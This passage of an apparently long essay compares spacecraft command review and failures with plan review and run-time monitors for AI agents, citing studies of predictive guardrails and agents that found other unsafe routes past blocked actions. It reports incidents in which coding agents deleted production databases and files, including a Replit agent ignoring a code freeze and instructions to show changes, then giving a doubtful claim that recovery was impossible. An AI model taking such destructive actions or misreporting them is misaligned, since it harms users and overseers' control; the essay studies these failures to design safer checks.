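Testing found 57 anomalies, including several critical ones in how the planner managed heating. Engineers fixed some in the software and worked around others, for example by adding a flight rule, so operators still have to catch some of the planner's weaknesses when they review a plan.

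Perseverance also has run-time checks on its driving. Verma, Maimone and colleagues, in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020*, describe software that tests for dozens of faults eight times a second while the rover moves. For each drive, people set how far the rover may tilt, how much its wheels may slip and when it must stop. With these limits in place, Perseverance once drove 699.9 metres over three sols without anyone confirming its position in between.

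On sol 548, the team planned a drive of 200 metres with a slip limit of 60%. The rover stopped after 20 metres, on a sandy ripple, because its slip had reached 65.5%. It had crossed the same spot four months earlier with much less trouble, so reviewers had good reason to think the route was safe. The team studied the data and raised the limit to 90%, but the rover stopped again when its average slip over 1.5 metres reached 78%. After another change to the limits, it got across on the third attempt. The software detected a problem that the plan's reviewers could not have foreseen, but people had to decide whether it was safe to continue.

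### What operators need when decisions move on board

JPL spent two years studying how operators would work with spacecraft that make more of their own decisions. In *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) conclude that operators would specify goals and priorities instead of command sequences. Before uplink, operators would run many simulations with different task durations, power use and surroundings.

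Operators' work after the event would change even more. With a fixed sequence, they can compare the data from the spacecraft with a single prediction. A spacecraft that schedules its own activities can have two very different days that are both correct, so operators have to reconstruct what it did and why. JPL has a tool that does part of this for Perseverance by rerunning the planner's code on Earth from the same starting conditions.

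Castano and colleagues also warn that a good planner can hide a failing part. If a battery weakens, for instance, the planner may schedule less work. Every action would pass its checks, and operators might not notice the problem unless they looked at the battery directly.

The study proposes a new job, the autonomy engineer, for someone who understands both the planner and traditional operations. Spacecraft operators tried the arrangement in an exercise lasting several days, using mock-ups of the new tools to run an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. They could direct the spacecraft and interpret its decisions with confidence. An exercise like this gives weaker evidence about whether they would have noticed a bad decision.

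### The case for still reading the plan

People who favour plan review reply that checking single actions detects harm late. Wang and colleagues describe a robot told to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. AgentSpec's rule about pouring stops the robot only after it has found the mug, filled it, picked it up and gone to the laptop. Anyone who read the five steps before the robot moved would have seen the problem.

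Stopping an agent at the last moment is good enough for a robot that has not yet spilled anything, but it may not be when the agent is partway through a task. If a check stops an agent halfway through moving customer records to a new database, the records may be split between the old database and the new one. A rover that stops on sand can usually wait there for instructions, but a half-finished migration may already be causing trouble for customers.

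Checking one action at a time can also waste effort. In the earlier energy example, a run-time check would let the rover spend 20 Wh heating its motors, leaving 40 Wh in the battery. It would then block the drive because driving would take the charge below the 30 Wh minimum, so the energy spent on heating would be wasted.

Harm can also come from a combination of steps that are each acceptable. Run-time checks can take earlier steps into account to some extent, since AgentSpec's conditions can refer to the agent's earlier actions and auto mode's classifier receives the earlier tool calls as input. But they can't detect a harmful combination until enough of it has happened. They also can't establish, as Soteria's proofs can, whether an agent will do something it is supposed to do later.

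Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of work. In one study they reviewed, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. CAPER's agents safely completed nearly half of the SABER tasks, so blocking actions doesn't have to reduce safe task completion this much.

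Perseverance is also weaker support for relying on run-time checks than it first appears, because people choose the rover's activities and write the command sequences that carry them out. Its planner chooses when to do them. A coding agent comes up with its own actions as well as deciding when to take them.

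## What command review caught and missed in spacecraft failures

Mission operations is the main precedent for reviewing whole plans, so its record is a fair test of such review. Operators have sent commands that disabled working spacecraft, some permanently. Records of four such errors between 1988 and 2023 show, in varying detail, which checks existed, whether anyone ran them, and what happened on board afterwards.

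### Phobos 1, 1988

The Soviet Union launched Phobos 1 on 7 July 1988 to study Mars and its moon Phobos. At the end of August, controllers sent it a long series of commands with one character wrong or missing. Donald Norman, of the University of California, San Diego, quotes a report in *Science* that a controller had left out a single letter. The spacecraft's computer interpreted the faulty command as an order to start a test sequence that engineers had meant to use only on the ground.

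According to The Space Review, the error switched off attitude control, the system that keeps a spacecraft facing the right way. Phobos 1 could no longer keep its solar panels pointed at the Sun, and its batteries drained. HEASARC, a NASA archive, dates the shutdown to 2 September. Controllers expected a transmission that day and received nothing.

According to a widely repeated account, a ground computer was supposed to proofread all commands before uplink, but it was out of order, and a technician sent these commands without waiting for the repair. If that is right, the operators had a check and skipped it.

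The computer might have missed the mistake if it had checked only whether each command existed, because the faulty text was still something the spacecraft could carry out. It would have caught the mistake by checking against a list of commands approved for use in flight, which would have excluded the test sequence, or against a flight rule that prohibited switching off attitude control on the way to Mars.

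The engineers knew that the test sequence was still in the spacecraft's permanent memory. To remove it, they would have had to replace the whole computer, and they decided against that because the launch was close. *Science* put the outcome down to "malignant bad luck". Norman asks why it wasn't bad design, since somebody had designed a command language in which such a small slip could have such serious effects. The Space Review also blames a lack of safeguards in the flight software. On this view, the proofreading computer was the only safeguard against a hazard that the designers could have removed.

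### Mars Global Surveyor, 2006

Operators lost contact with NASA's Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, after it had worked for ten years. *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal NASA review board, traces the loss to a discrepancy too small to matter on its own.

In September 2005, operators updated the direction in which the main antenna should point in contingency mode, the protective state the spacecraft entered when something went wrong. They updated the spacecraft's two redundant control systems at different times and entered the number with slightly different precision. A later readout of the full memory showed that the two copies disagreed, so the team set out to make them match.

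In June 2006, the team sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. This disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn, and corrupted the antenna direction for contingency mode. Neither setting caused any trouble for five months. Then, on 2 November:

1. Operators commanded the solar panels to turn away from the Sun, to control the spacecraft's temperature.
2. Without its limits, one panel turned until it hit its mechanical stop.
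3. Fault protection registered a stuck joint and put the spacecraft into contingency mode, in an orientation that left one battery in direct sunlight.
4. The battery overheated. The power software misinterpreted this as overcharging and stopped charging it.
5. The other battery could not carry the full electrical load, and both were empty, probably within 12 hours.
6. The corrupted setting pointed the antenna away from Earth, so controllers could not find out about the heat or the failing power.

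Checking afterwards did not help. During a 13-minute contact on 2 November, the spacecraft reported numerous alarms but showed no sign of immediate danger. By the next contact, about two hours later, the main receivers could not detect its signal.

The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were inadequate to catch the errors. A program that compared each address with a map of the spacecraft's memory would have had a good chance of catching the June mistake before uplink. Another full memory readout after uplink could also have caught it, since an earlier readout had revealed a much smaller discrepancy. The team would then have had up to five months to repair the damage.

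A review of the November command alone would probably have found nothing wrong, because turning the panels was routine and was safe as long as the limits were in place. Even a detailed simulation would have shown the panel hitting its stop only if engineers had loaded it with the values actually on board, rather than the ones they thought were there.

According to JPL, the board planned to recommend more thorough reviews of all non-routine changes to stored data before upload. It also wanted missions to check whether their contingency modes could cause overheating. But NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007) describes the faulty upload as a "routine memory load command". If the team had also considered it routine, a stricter procedure for non-routine changes would not have covered it.

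The spacecraft was in its fourth mission extension, and NASA had cut its budget and staff, as is typical for such long missions. The board found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk. It also found that the team should have periodically reviewed whether the stored settings still suited the spacecraft.

### Hitomi, 2016

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) launched Hitomi, an X-ray astronomy satellite, on 17 February 2016. It broke apart on 26 March. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) describes two faults. A flaw in how the satellite worked out its orientation started a slow rotation. Wrong thruster settings, which operators had uploaded a month earlier, then caused a recovery attempt to spin the satellite so fast that its solar panels broke off.

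After launch, the satellite extended a long structure, which changed its balance and therefore some of its control settings. On 25 February, JAXA and the company that supported its operations decided to update the thruster settings as well, to match the thrusters' actual performance. The operations plan didn't include this step, and the two organisations never shared which settings would change or how.

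One software tool calculated 24 numbers, for four thrusters and six directions of turning. Six of the numbers were negative, and the operator had to enter them as positive numbers in a second tool. The operator had used both tools before but was new to this task and didn't know the signs had to be changed. The tools had no manual because their developers had built them for their own tests.

JAXA gives a simplified example of what the wrong signs did. The control software commands 100 units of turning force in the negative direction around one axis, so thrusters 2 and 4 should fire. To save fuel, the software always subtracts the smallest of the four firing times from all four.

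| Thruster | Firing time with the correct signs | Firing time with the wrong signs | The same after subtracting −100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

A thruster can't fire for a negative time, but the subtraction turned the impossible values into plausible ones for the other two thrusters. Thrusters 1 and 3 turn the satellite in the positive direction, so when it was already spinning that way, every attempt to slow it down made it spin faster.

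The operators had a simulator that could test the settings before uplink. The person in charge at the support company asked a colleague to run it, but only in conversation and without making clear that the new thruster settings needed verifying, so nobody verified them. JAXA did not notice the omission and ordered the upload, and an operator sent the settings on 28 February. Neither organisation had a step requiring someone to confirm the test results before work continued.

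The skipped test would very likely have caught the error. When JAXA simulated the wrong settings after the loss, the satellite's rotation accelerated until the solar panels would have broken off. But the test would have had to include the mode in which thrusters control the satellite, because Hitomi normally steered with spinning wheels. A much simpler check that rejected negative numbers would also have stopped the operator at once, because all the values should have been positive.

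The settings did no harm until 26 March, when Hitomi finished turning towards a new target. Its software estimated its orientation from a sensor that measures rotation, and corrected that sensor's errors using a star tracker, a camera that tracks stars. Just after the turn, the star tracker dropped out, leaving the software with an estimate of 21.7 degrees per hour for the rotation sensor's error. The software wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating and used the wheels to counteract this, which made it rotate. By the time the star tracker recovered, its readings differed from the software's orientation estimate by more than one degree, and the software was designed to reject readings that far off.

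A Sun sensor could have shown that the satellite was pointing the wrong way. The designers had left it out of this decision because the satellite normally pointed in a wider range of directions than the sensor could cover, and they did not want needless interruptions to observations. Data from three contacts that morning showed the wrong orientation, but those contacts were for measuring the satellite's distance, and nobody checked its condition.

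The wheels absorbed momentum until they neared their limit, so the satellite switched to a safe mode that used the thrusters. This mode was designed to find the Sun, turn the panels towards it and wait for instructions, provided its settings were correct. JAXA estimates that the satellite broke up about half an hour after the switch.

JAXA now requires operators to use control settings that they verified before launch, wherever possible. They may send other settings only after testing them on a simulator or a comparable system. The rule would have covered Hitomi's thruster settings, but operators could still forget to follow it in a busy week. Uplink software that blocked any file without a recorded test result would be a more reliable safeguard.

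### Voyager 2, 2023

On 21 July 2023, controllers sent a series of planned commands to Voyager 2, then 19.9 billion kilometres from Earth. JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) reports that the commands inadvertently turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. The spacecraft could no longer receive commands or return data. Hackaday's *Voyager Command Glitch Causes Unplanned Pause in Communications* (2023) gives the antenna's beam width as 2.3 degrees in one radio band and 0.5 degrees in the other. Even the wider beam extends only 1.15 degrees either side of its centre, so Earth was outside both.

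Controllers accidentally sent Voyager 2 a wrong command, according to the Associated Press report *NASA listens for Voyager 2 spacecraft after wrong command cuts contact* (Dunn, 2023). JPL's account doesn't identify the mistake or describe the checks the commands went through, so the case shows only that an error got past them. A simulation that tracked the angle between the antenna and Earth should have revealed the problem if it ran the same commands the controllers sent.

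Voyager 2 had a safeguard that did not depend on anyone noticing the error. Its software resets its orientation several times a year to keep the antenna pointing at Earth. The next reset was due on 15 October, so the mission expected to be out of contact for at most 86 days. On 1 August, JPL announced that several antennas working together had detected a faint signal, showing that the spacecraft was still operating. NASA then used its antenna in Canberra to "shout" a command to turn back towards Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and data began to return on 4 August, two weeks after the mistake.

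On Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi, the faulty uploads had corrupted settings that the protective modes used, so entering those modes left the spacecraft worse off. On Voyager 2, the faulty commands evidently left the reset intact. Fault protection can make up for an error that command review missed only if the error hasn't also disabled that protection. Reviewers therefore have reason to look hardest at changes to emergency settings, which may have no visible effect for weeks or months.

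### Fifty-five software incidents

These four cases are notable because something went wrong, so they can't show how common such errors are. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examines 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly. About 90% are from aerospace, including 31 that involve spacecraft, and the rest are well-known medical and commercial failures.

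Prokop sorted the incidents by where in the software the error originated:

| Origin of the error | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code or logic | 32 | 58% |
| Configurable data | 9 | 16% |
| Unexpected sensor input | 8 | 15% |
| Command or operator input | 6 | 11% |

The six command errors include those on Viking 1, Phobos 1 and Voyager 2. The data errors include a missing decimal point in a file that contributed to the loss of a Milstar satellite in 1999, and the confusion of metric and imperial units that destroyed Mars Climate Orbiter the same year. By this classification, a review of commands and data before use could have caught at most about 15 of the 55 incidents, or 27%. The other 40 began in the code or with unexpected sensor readings, and could have happened even with a correct command file.

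Even 15 is generous, since it includes a Facebook outage and the failure of a database of notices for pilots. But Prokop classifies incidents by how the software misbehaved, not by root cause, so the losses of Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi count as errors in code or logic even though operators had uploaded wrong values in both cases. Adding them would bring the total to 17, or 31%. The study also classifies the 2005 loss of the CryoSat-1 satellite as a code error, though a missing command caused it. The share depends a good deal on the classification, but command review still could not have caught most of the incidents.

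We can't calculate from this sample what share of faulty commands reviewers catch, because Prokop's six command incidents are all errors they missed. If reviewers had caught six others, the catch rate would be 50%, and if they had caught 594, it would be 99%. The list would be the same in both cases. It also doesn't include every miss. Two NASA teams included every incident they could find with credible documentation, and a lost spacecraft leaves much more documentation than a lost afternoon of observations.

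Prokop also found that the software produced wrong output in 85% of the incidents and stopped or gave no output in the other 15%. When review fails, a timer can easily detect that a computer has gone silent, but it is much harder to detect that one is sending plausible but wrong instructions, as Hitomi's did.

### How often JPL sends a faulty file

JPL has tried to measure these errors more systematically. *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors* (Meshkat and Bryant, 2013) lists what JPL counts as a command file error, regardless of the consequences: an error in a file sent to the spacecraft, an error in the process of developing and delivering a file, or the omission of a file that operators should have sent.

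*Command Errors* instead defines an error by its effect on the spacecraft, which may reject the command, enter a fault condition, suffer some harm, or fail to do what the operators intended. By JPL's definition, Hitomi's thruster settings would have been an error on 28 February, when they were uploaded. By the definition in *Command Errors*, there was arguably no error until the thrusters fired almost a month later. Counting errors regardless of their effects gives a team many more chances to learn from harmless ones.

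In *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors*, Meshkat examined how the monthly number of these errors correlated with other quantities. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The number of errors had a correlation of 0.57 with the number of files sent and 0.53 with novelty, meaning how unfamiliar the month's operations were. Its correlation was only 0.31 with the number of commands and 0.22 with the team's general level of activity.

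The effect of novelty is hard to separate from that of sending more files, because the two are correlated (0.58). Together they accounted for about 40% of the variation in errors, and all the measured variables accounted for about 50%. Still, the link with novelty makes sense, because review relies heavily on files that have worked before. If the link also holds for AI agents, it is a problem for plan review, since an agent may write a new plan for every request.

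Meshkat also presents a spreadsheet that estimates how many errors a team should expect. It assumes that each file independently has a small chance of containing an error, and that this chance is 50% higher in months of unfamiliar work. If a team sends 30 files in a month and each has a 1% chance of an error, the expected number of errors is 0.3 and the chance of at least one is 26%. In an unfamiliar month, the chance per file rises to 1.5%, the expected number to 0.45, and the chance of at least one error to 36%. In both cases, the most likely result is a month without errors, so a team needs a long record to notice that its reviews have become less reliable.

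Using this tool, one project learned to expect an error about every two months during unfamiliar operations. A long run without errors later in the mission was less impressive than it looked because the team was by then sending few commands, most of them repetitive.

A second model estimates the probability of a command error from factors such as training, procedures, communication and the quality of simulations:

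| Mission phase | Modelled probability of a command error |
| --- | --- |
| Average | 1.65% |
| Early phase or critical event | 1.84% |
| Cruise | 0.78% |

The probability is more than twice as high in early or critical phases as in cruise, the quiet part of a journey between planets. But these figures depend on the probabilities the model's builders assigned to each factor, so they are not measured error rates.

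### The 2002 review of uplink errors

JPL reviewed its whole uplink process for sending commands in 2002, before Mars Global Surveyor failed. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005) reports that a history of command problems on Mars Global Surveyor, Stardust, Mars Odyssey and Genesis led to the review. The two most important of its nine recommendations were to give each command a unique and clear identifier, and to train flight teams periodically in command processes.

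A clear identifier makes it harder to pick or type the wrong command, which is close to what went wrong on Phobos 1. It alone would not have prevented the June 2006 error on Mars Global Surveyor, because the team could choose the right command for writing to memory and still give it the wrong address.

NASA says that the rate of command errors fell on later JPL missions as a result of the recommendations. Differences between missions may also have contributed, because the number of errors is related to how many files a mission sends and how unfamiliar its operations are. The loss of Mars Global Surveyor shows that one of the missions that prompted the review still had a serious gap four years later.

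### Errors that never left the ground

Missions rarely publish how many errors reviewers catch before uplink, though that number would be the best evidence for command review. An error in flight leads to an incident report and sometimes an investigation, while one caught on the ground may lead only to a corrected file.

JPL's older incident records have the same limitation. *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations* examined 1,580 reports of incidents and anomalies on the Voyager and Magellan missions from 1977 to 1991, and classed 38% of the errors as human. People were therefore a major source of trouble in operations, but the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes other people had stopped. It also includes human errors other than faulty commands.

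Meshkat's second model gives indirect evidence about what command review catches. In the model, the average probability of a mistake is about 24%, and that of a slip in carrying out the work is about the same, compared with 1.65% for a command error. Most human errors in the model therefore never become command errors. This is probably true of real operations too, but the model does not measure how many errors reviewers caught.

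The recollection, mentioned earlier, of how often LADEE's flight rule checker found errors comes closest to such a count, but it is too rough to calculate a catch rate from.

### Which check catches which error

The failures show fairly clearly which errors each kind of check can find. Reviewers need fresh data from the spacecraft to find a stale state, meaning that the spacecraft's condition has changed since the team last recorded it. A wrong model may become apparent only during the run, as it did when Perseverance stopped on the sandy ripple.

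None of the studies above measured how many errors of each type a given check catches, so the table is a judgement based on the cases and how the checks work.

| Type of error | Example | Check most likely to catch it | How the error can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malformed command | A misspelt name or a missing argument | Static check against the command list | The misspelling forms another valid command |
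| Forbidden combination | Switching off attitude control during flight | Flight rule check | No rule covers it, or the checker can't determine the condition |
| Wrong value of a valid form | Hitomi's thruster settings, or the wrong memory addresses on Mars Global Surveyor | Range check, comparison with an independent source, or simulation | The value is within range and the simulation never uses it |
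| Wrong model | A drive over sand that is softer than predicted | Test on real hardware or a short trial, then limits enforced on board | The test conditions differ from the real ones |
| Stale state | Turning the solar panels after their limits had gone from memory | Fresh readout of the spacecraft's memory and condition before review | The state changes again after the readout |
| Omission | The missing command on CryoSat-1, or the simulation that nobody ran for Hitomi | Comparison with a list of required commands, files and tests | The list leaves out the same item |

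## Whether an agent's surroundings can be simulated and its rules written down

Engineers knew the Hitomi satellite well enough to build a simulator that could have caught its wrong thruster settings. A spacecraft team operates one machine, with a fixed list of commands and often years of test data. An AI agent may work on software that changed yesterday, on websites that somebody else runs, and with people who can reply however they like. Its reviewers can use spacecraft teams' methods only if they can predict the effects of its actions and write down which effects are unacceptable.

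### How the two settings compare

| | Spacecraft | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands | A fixed list with defined arguments | Anything from a few booking tools to a shell that can run any program |
| Known state | Minutes to hours old, but engineers can forecast it | Up to date when the agent looks, but much of it is out of view and others can change it |
| Rules | Hundreds to thousands of flight rules | Sometimes a written policy, often only what the user has in mind |
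| Reversibility | A wrong command can end the mission | An edit is easy to undo, a sent email isn't |
| Time for review | Hours, often while the rover is idle anyway | Seconds, unless somebody makes the agent wait |

An airline's booking agent is fairly close to a spacecraft in how well its surroundings can be simulated and its rules written down, but a coding agent with a shell is much further away. Even a short shell command can depend on state that a reviewer can't see. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained why GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted some users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most cases occurred when Codex had full access to the computer and no sandbox. The model tried to change $HOME, a setting that normally points to the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted $HOME by mistake. The same delete command can remove temporary files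 or the user's personal folder, depending on where $HOME points when it runs.

Reviewers can also be wrong about what is reversible. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database (the live one that customers use) of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Tom's Hardware reports that the cloud provider's interface also wiped the backups that would normally have limited the damage. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

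Software teams do have some advantages over spacecraft operators. They can often make an exact copy of a project's code and files in a few seconds, whereas JPL has no copy of Mars to test on. They can also read a server's current state just before a risky step, without the signal delay that spacecraft operators face. And although agents act quickly, a team can usually make one wait an hour before a deletion.

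### Tools that print their changes

Agents have several substitutes for a digital twin. The strongest are tools that can do a dry run, which reports what a plan would change without making the changes. One example is Terraform, which engineers use to manage servers, networks and databases in the cloud. Engineers write files describing the resources the system should have, and Terraform records the ones it has created in a state file. Its "plan" command compares the engineers' files with this record, checks the current condition of the recorded resources with the cloud provider, and prints what Terraform would create, change or destroy.

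Terraform's printed plan can reveal effects that aren't obvious from the edit. For example, Amazon's database service can't turn on encryption for an existing database, so a one-line edit that switches it on makes Terraform replace the database with a new, empty one. The plan lists one database to destroy, while someone reading only the edit might welcome it as a security improvement.

A program can also read the printed plan and reject it if it would destroy a database, which is very close to a flight rule check. But the dry run is only as accurate as the state file. If the file is missing, Terraform has no record of the existing system and plans to build all of it again.

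### Transactions and copies

A database transaction groups several changes so that they all take effect or none do. An agent can make its changes inside a transaction, check the result, and then commit them or roll them back. Suppose it has to delete customers who haven't logged in for two years, and the team expects to delete about 400. If the command deletes 38,000 rows, perhaps because people who use the phone app have no login date, a limit of 1,000 rows would trigger a rollback.

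This check uses the real data, so it needs no model of the database. However, it covers only changes inside that database. A long review may also hold up other users, because the database locks the affected rows until the transaction ends. The check may also miss the largest deletions. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the command that deletes an entire database can't run inside a transaction, and neither can a request to the cloud provider to delete the machine it runs on.

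A sandbox copy, such as the container where CAPER tries out commands, handles a wider range of actions. But the copy must be complete enough to behave like the original, and isolated enough that nothing done in it affects the original. Setting up the trial can also be dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a case in which the test caused the kind of loss it was meant to prevent.

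### Asking a model what will happen

Where nobody can copy the surroundings, a language model can try to predict how they will respond. Researchers call a model that does this a world model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven settings, including shells, websites and Android phones. It computes

ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ)

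where c describes the setting, the o's are what the agent has observed, the a's are its actions up to the one under consideration, and ôₜ₊₁ is the predicted response. For example, the model can predict the error message from a script that runs out of memory, or the checkout page that follows a tap on "Buy Now".

The Qwen Team says it uses simulation partly because real trials are infeasible when an operation is irreversible. But it uses its simulator to train agents, and an occasional wrong response from the simulator does little damage in training. A safety check may cause serious damage if it relies on a wrong response to approve a deletion.

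Prediction accuracy is encouraging only when models predict a short way ahead. *R-WoM* (2025) gave models a computer screen and an action, and asked which of two screens came next. The wrong option was the screen from the same run whose wording was most similar to the correct one. The models were right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Reviewers often need more detail than such tests require. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for predicting a tool's reply that requires the structure of any structured data but not its values. A prediction that the reply will contain a number of deleted rows does not help a reviewer who needs to know whether that number is 4 or 4 million. The paper also found that language models acting as judges can give high scores to meaningless predictions. Qwen's benchmark reduces this problem by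 basing its judgements on the real response.

Small errors also add up over many predicted steps, just as they do over the many rules of a policy. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that a planner may favour the actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model wrongly clears one dangerous command in 20, and an agent keeps proposing different dangerous commands until one passes. The chance that the model clears one within 20 proposals is 64%.

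*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could predict rule violations in recorded runs, up to six actions ahead. Overall accuracy could be high even when a model missed many of the violations. If only 5 actions in 100 break a rule, for example, a model that never warns about anything is 95% accurate. Several models missed many more violations when predicting beyond the first action. In household tasks, detection was particularly weak when the models had only general safety advice or rules extracted from other tasks, so part of the difficulty of prediction comes from missing rules.

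### Whether the predictions prevented harm

Zhao and colleagues also had four models do office-style digital tasks, with limits on which tools and data they could use. Each model worked first without predictions, then with an optional prediction tool, and finally with a mandatory check that blocked any action predicted to be too risky. The safety scores measure how well the agents kept to the limits, and all scores are out of 100.

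| Model | Safety without predictions | Safety with optional predictions | Safety with compulsory check | Completion without predictions | Completion with compulsory check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

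The paper concludes that more reliance on predictions doesn't consistently make agents safer. That's right for the optional tool, but on these tasks the compulsory check raised every model's safety score. Gemini's gain may be noise, since Qwen's score without predictions varied by two points between three sets of runs. The check also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as working without predictions.

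In simulated household tasks, the results were worse. With the compulsory check, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three models. In one run, the agent was about to pour water when the check suggested a precaution. The precaution was impossible, so the agent went back to pouring.

The researchers then altered the feedback to find out what caused Qwen's gain. In one test, they replaced the explanation of each risk with unrelated text but kept the verdict on each action, so the check could still block risky actions. Safety rose by another 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. The explanations seem to have helped the agent finish its work more than stay within the limits. Reversing the verdicts gave the highest safety score in the experiment, 90.1, but a completion score of only 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing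 done has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score means little without a measure of completed work.

Running each action in a sandbox and using the observed result instead of a prediction did not help. Qwen scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as with predictions, and 78.3 for completion. Observation helped CAPER much more, probably because its test tasks hide the harm inside a tool, where only running the tool can reveal it. Harms such as using a forbidden tool or sending data to the wrong person are often visible in the action itself.

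Even a perfect simulator doesn't help if the agent uses it badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), agents could try their moves in an exact clone of the environment before making them. The tasks were games, navigation and robot manipulation, so the study measured success, not safety. Most models did worse on average with the clone available, though the GPT-5 family was an exception. Across these tasks and a set of visual puzzles, some agents ran a simulation less than 1% of the time. In Zhao and colleagues' digital tasks, agents consulted the optional tool in 25% to 47% of runs. These results suggest that agent designers should follow mission operations and not let whoever wrote the plan decide whether to simulate it.

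Claims of large safety gains from prediction also need a close look at the test used. An earlier version of *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) reported that a model of cause and effect reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a standard network. The new version explains that the model had learned no causal links. The test only required it to know that a variable takes the value it is set to. The harms that matter often come a step or two later, as when a database migration succeeds and the programs that depend on the old layout then fail.

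### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

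Lemkin had in effect asked for plan review. In screenshots that SFist (2025) describes, the agent acknowledged an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It deleted the database without first showing him that step, so he had no chance to reject it.

The missing protection was a simple rule that blocks every command that writes to the live database during a freeze. It has the form of a flight rule, and a program can check it without simulating anything. Lemkin's instruction existed only as text for the agent to follow. A read-only database account would have enforced it.

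The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" and that nobody could undo the deletion. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The agent's claim about recovery was also doubtful, since Replit's documentation, as The Stack points out, described a rollback that covered database changes. After an incident, people should check such claims against the documentation or try the recovery on a copy.

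### The DataTalks.Club deletion, February 2026

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes losing the system behind his online courses while using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. He put the website in the same Terraform setup as the courses to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them apart.

Grigorev's Terraform state file was still on his old computer. Claude did a dry run and began making the changes before he had gone through the plan. He then noticed a long list of new resources, asked why Terraform was creating so many, and learned that it had no record of the existing system. He stopped the process, but it had already created some duplicates.

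Grigorev told Claude to delete the duplicates, and gave it an archive of the old Terraform folder to help identify them. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the one that described the course system. It then proposed "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything listed in the state file, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it continue. The command deleted the network, the servers, a database with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Amazon took 24 hours to restore a copy that Grigorev couldn't see.

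There was a plan at both stages. The first was an exact list that nobody read in time. The second was a sentence of prose that included the harmful step, and Grigorev accepted it because "terraform destroy" doesn't specify which resources would be deleted. A dry run of the deletion would have listed them, including the live database. A rule against deleting databases would have blocked the deletion even if he had never noticed the change of state file.

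Grigorev now has the agent prepare a plan, which he reads before running the commands himself. He has also turned on deletion protection, so Amazon won't delete the database until someone turns the protection off.

### The test environment, September 2026

TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The deletion ran at almost 470 files a second, too fast for anyone watching to stop it in time.

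SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment containing junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere look like part of the current one. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The project's version history was also damaged beyond recovery.

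Any sensible plan for this job would have included clearing out the old test environment, so a reviewer would have had no reason to object. A list of the files to delete might not have helped much either, because files reached through a junction appear to be inside the test folder, though the total might have looked suspicious. A better rule would be that the agent can delete a file only if the checker follows every link and finds that the file's real location is inside the test folder.

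### Where the method carries over

Changes to cloud infrastructure resemble spacecraft commanding most closely. The infrastructure tool can list the exact changes in advance, a program can check that list against rules, and a delay of a few hours rarely matters. Planned changes to a live database are similar, because the agent can write the full script beforehand and the team can try it on a recent copy. Bookings and refunds are harder to rehearse, but they involve few tools and the company usually has a written policy, which is why Soteria could prove so much about the airline's plans.

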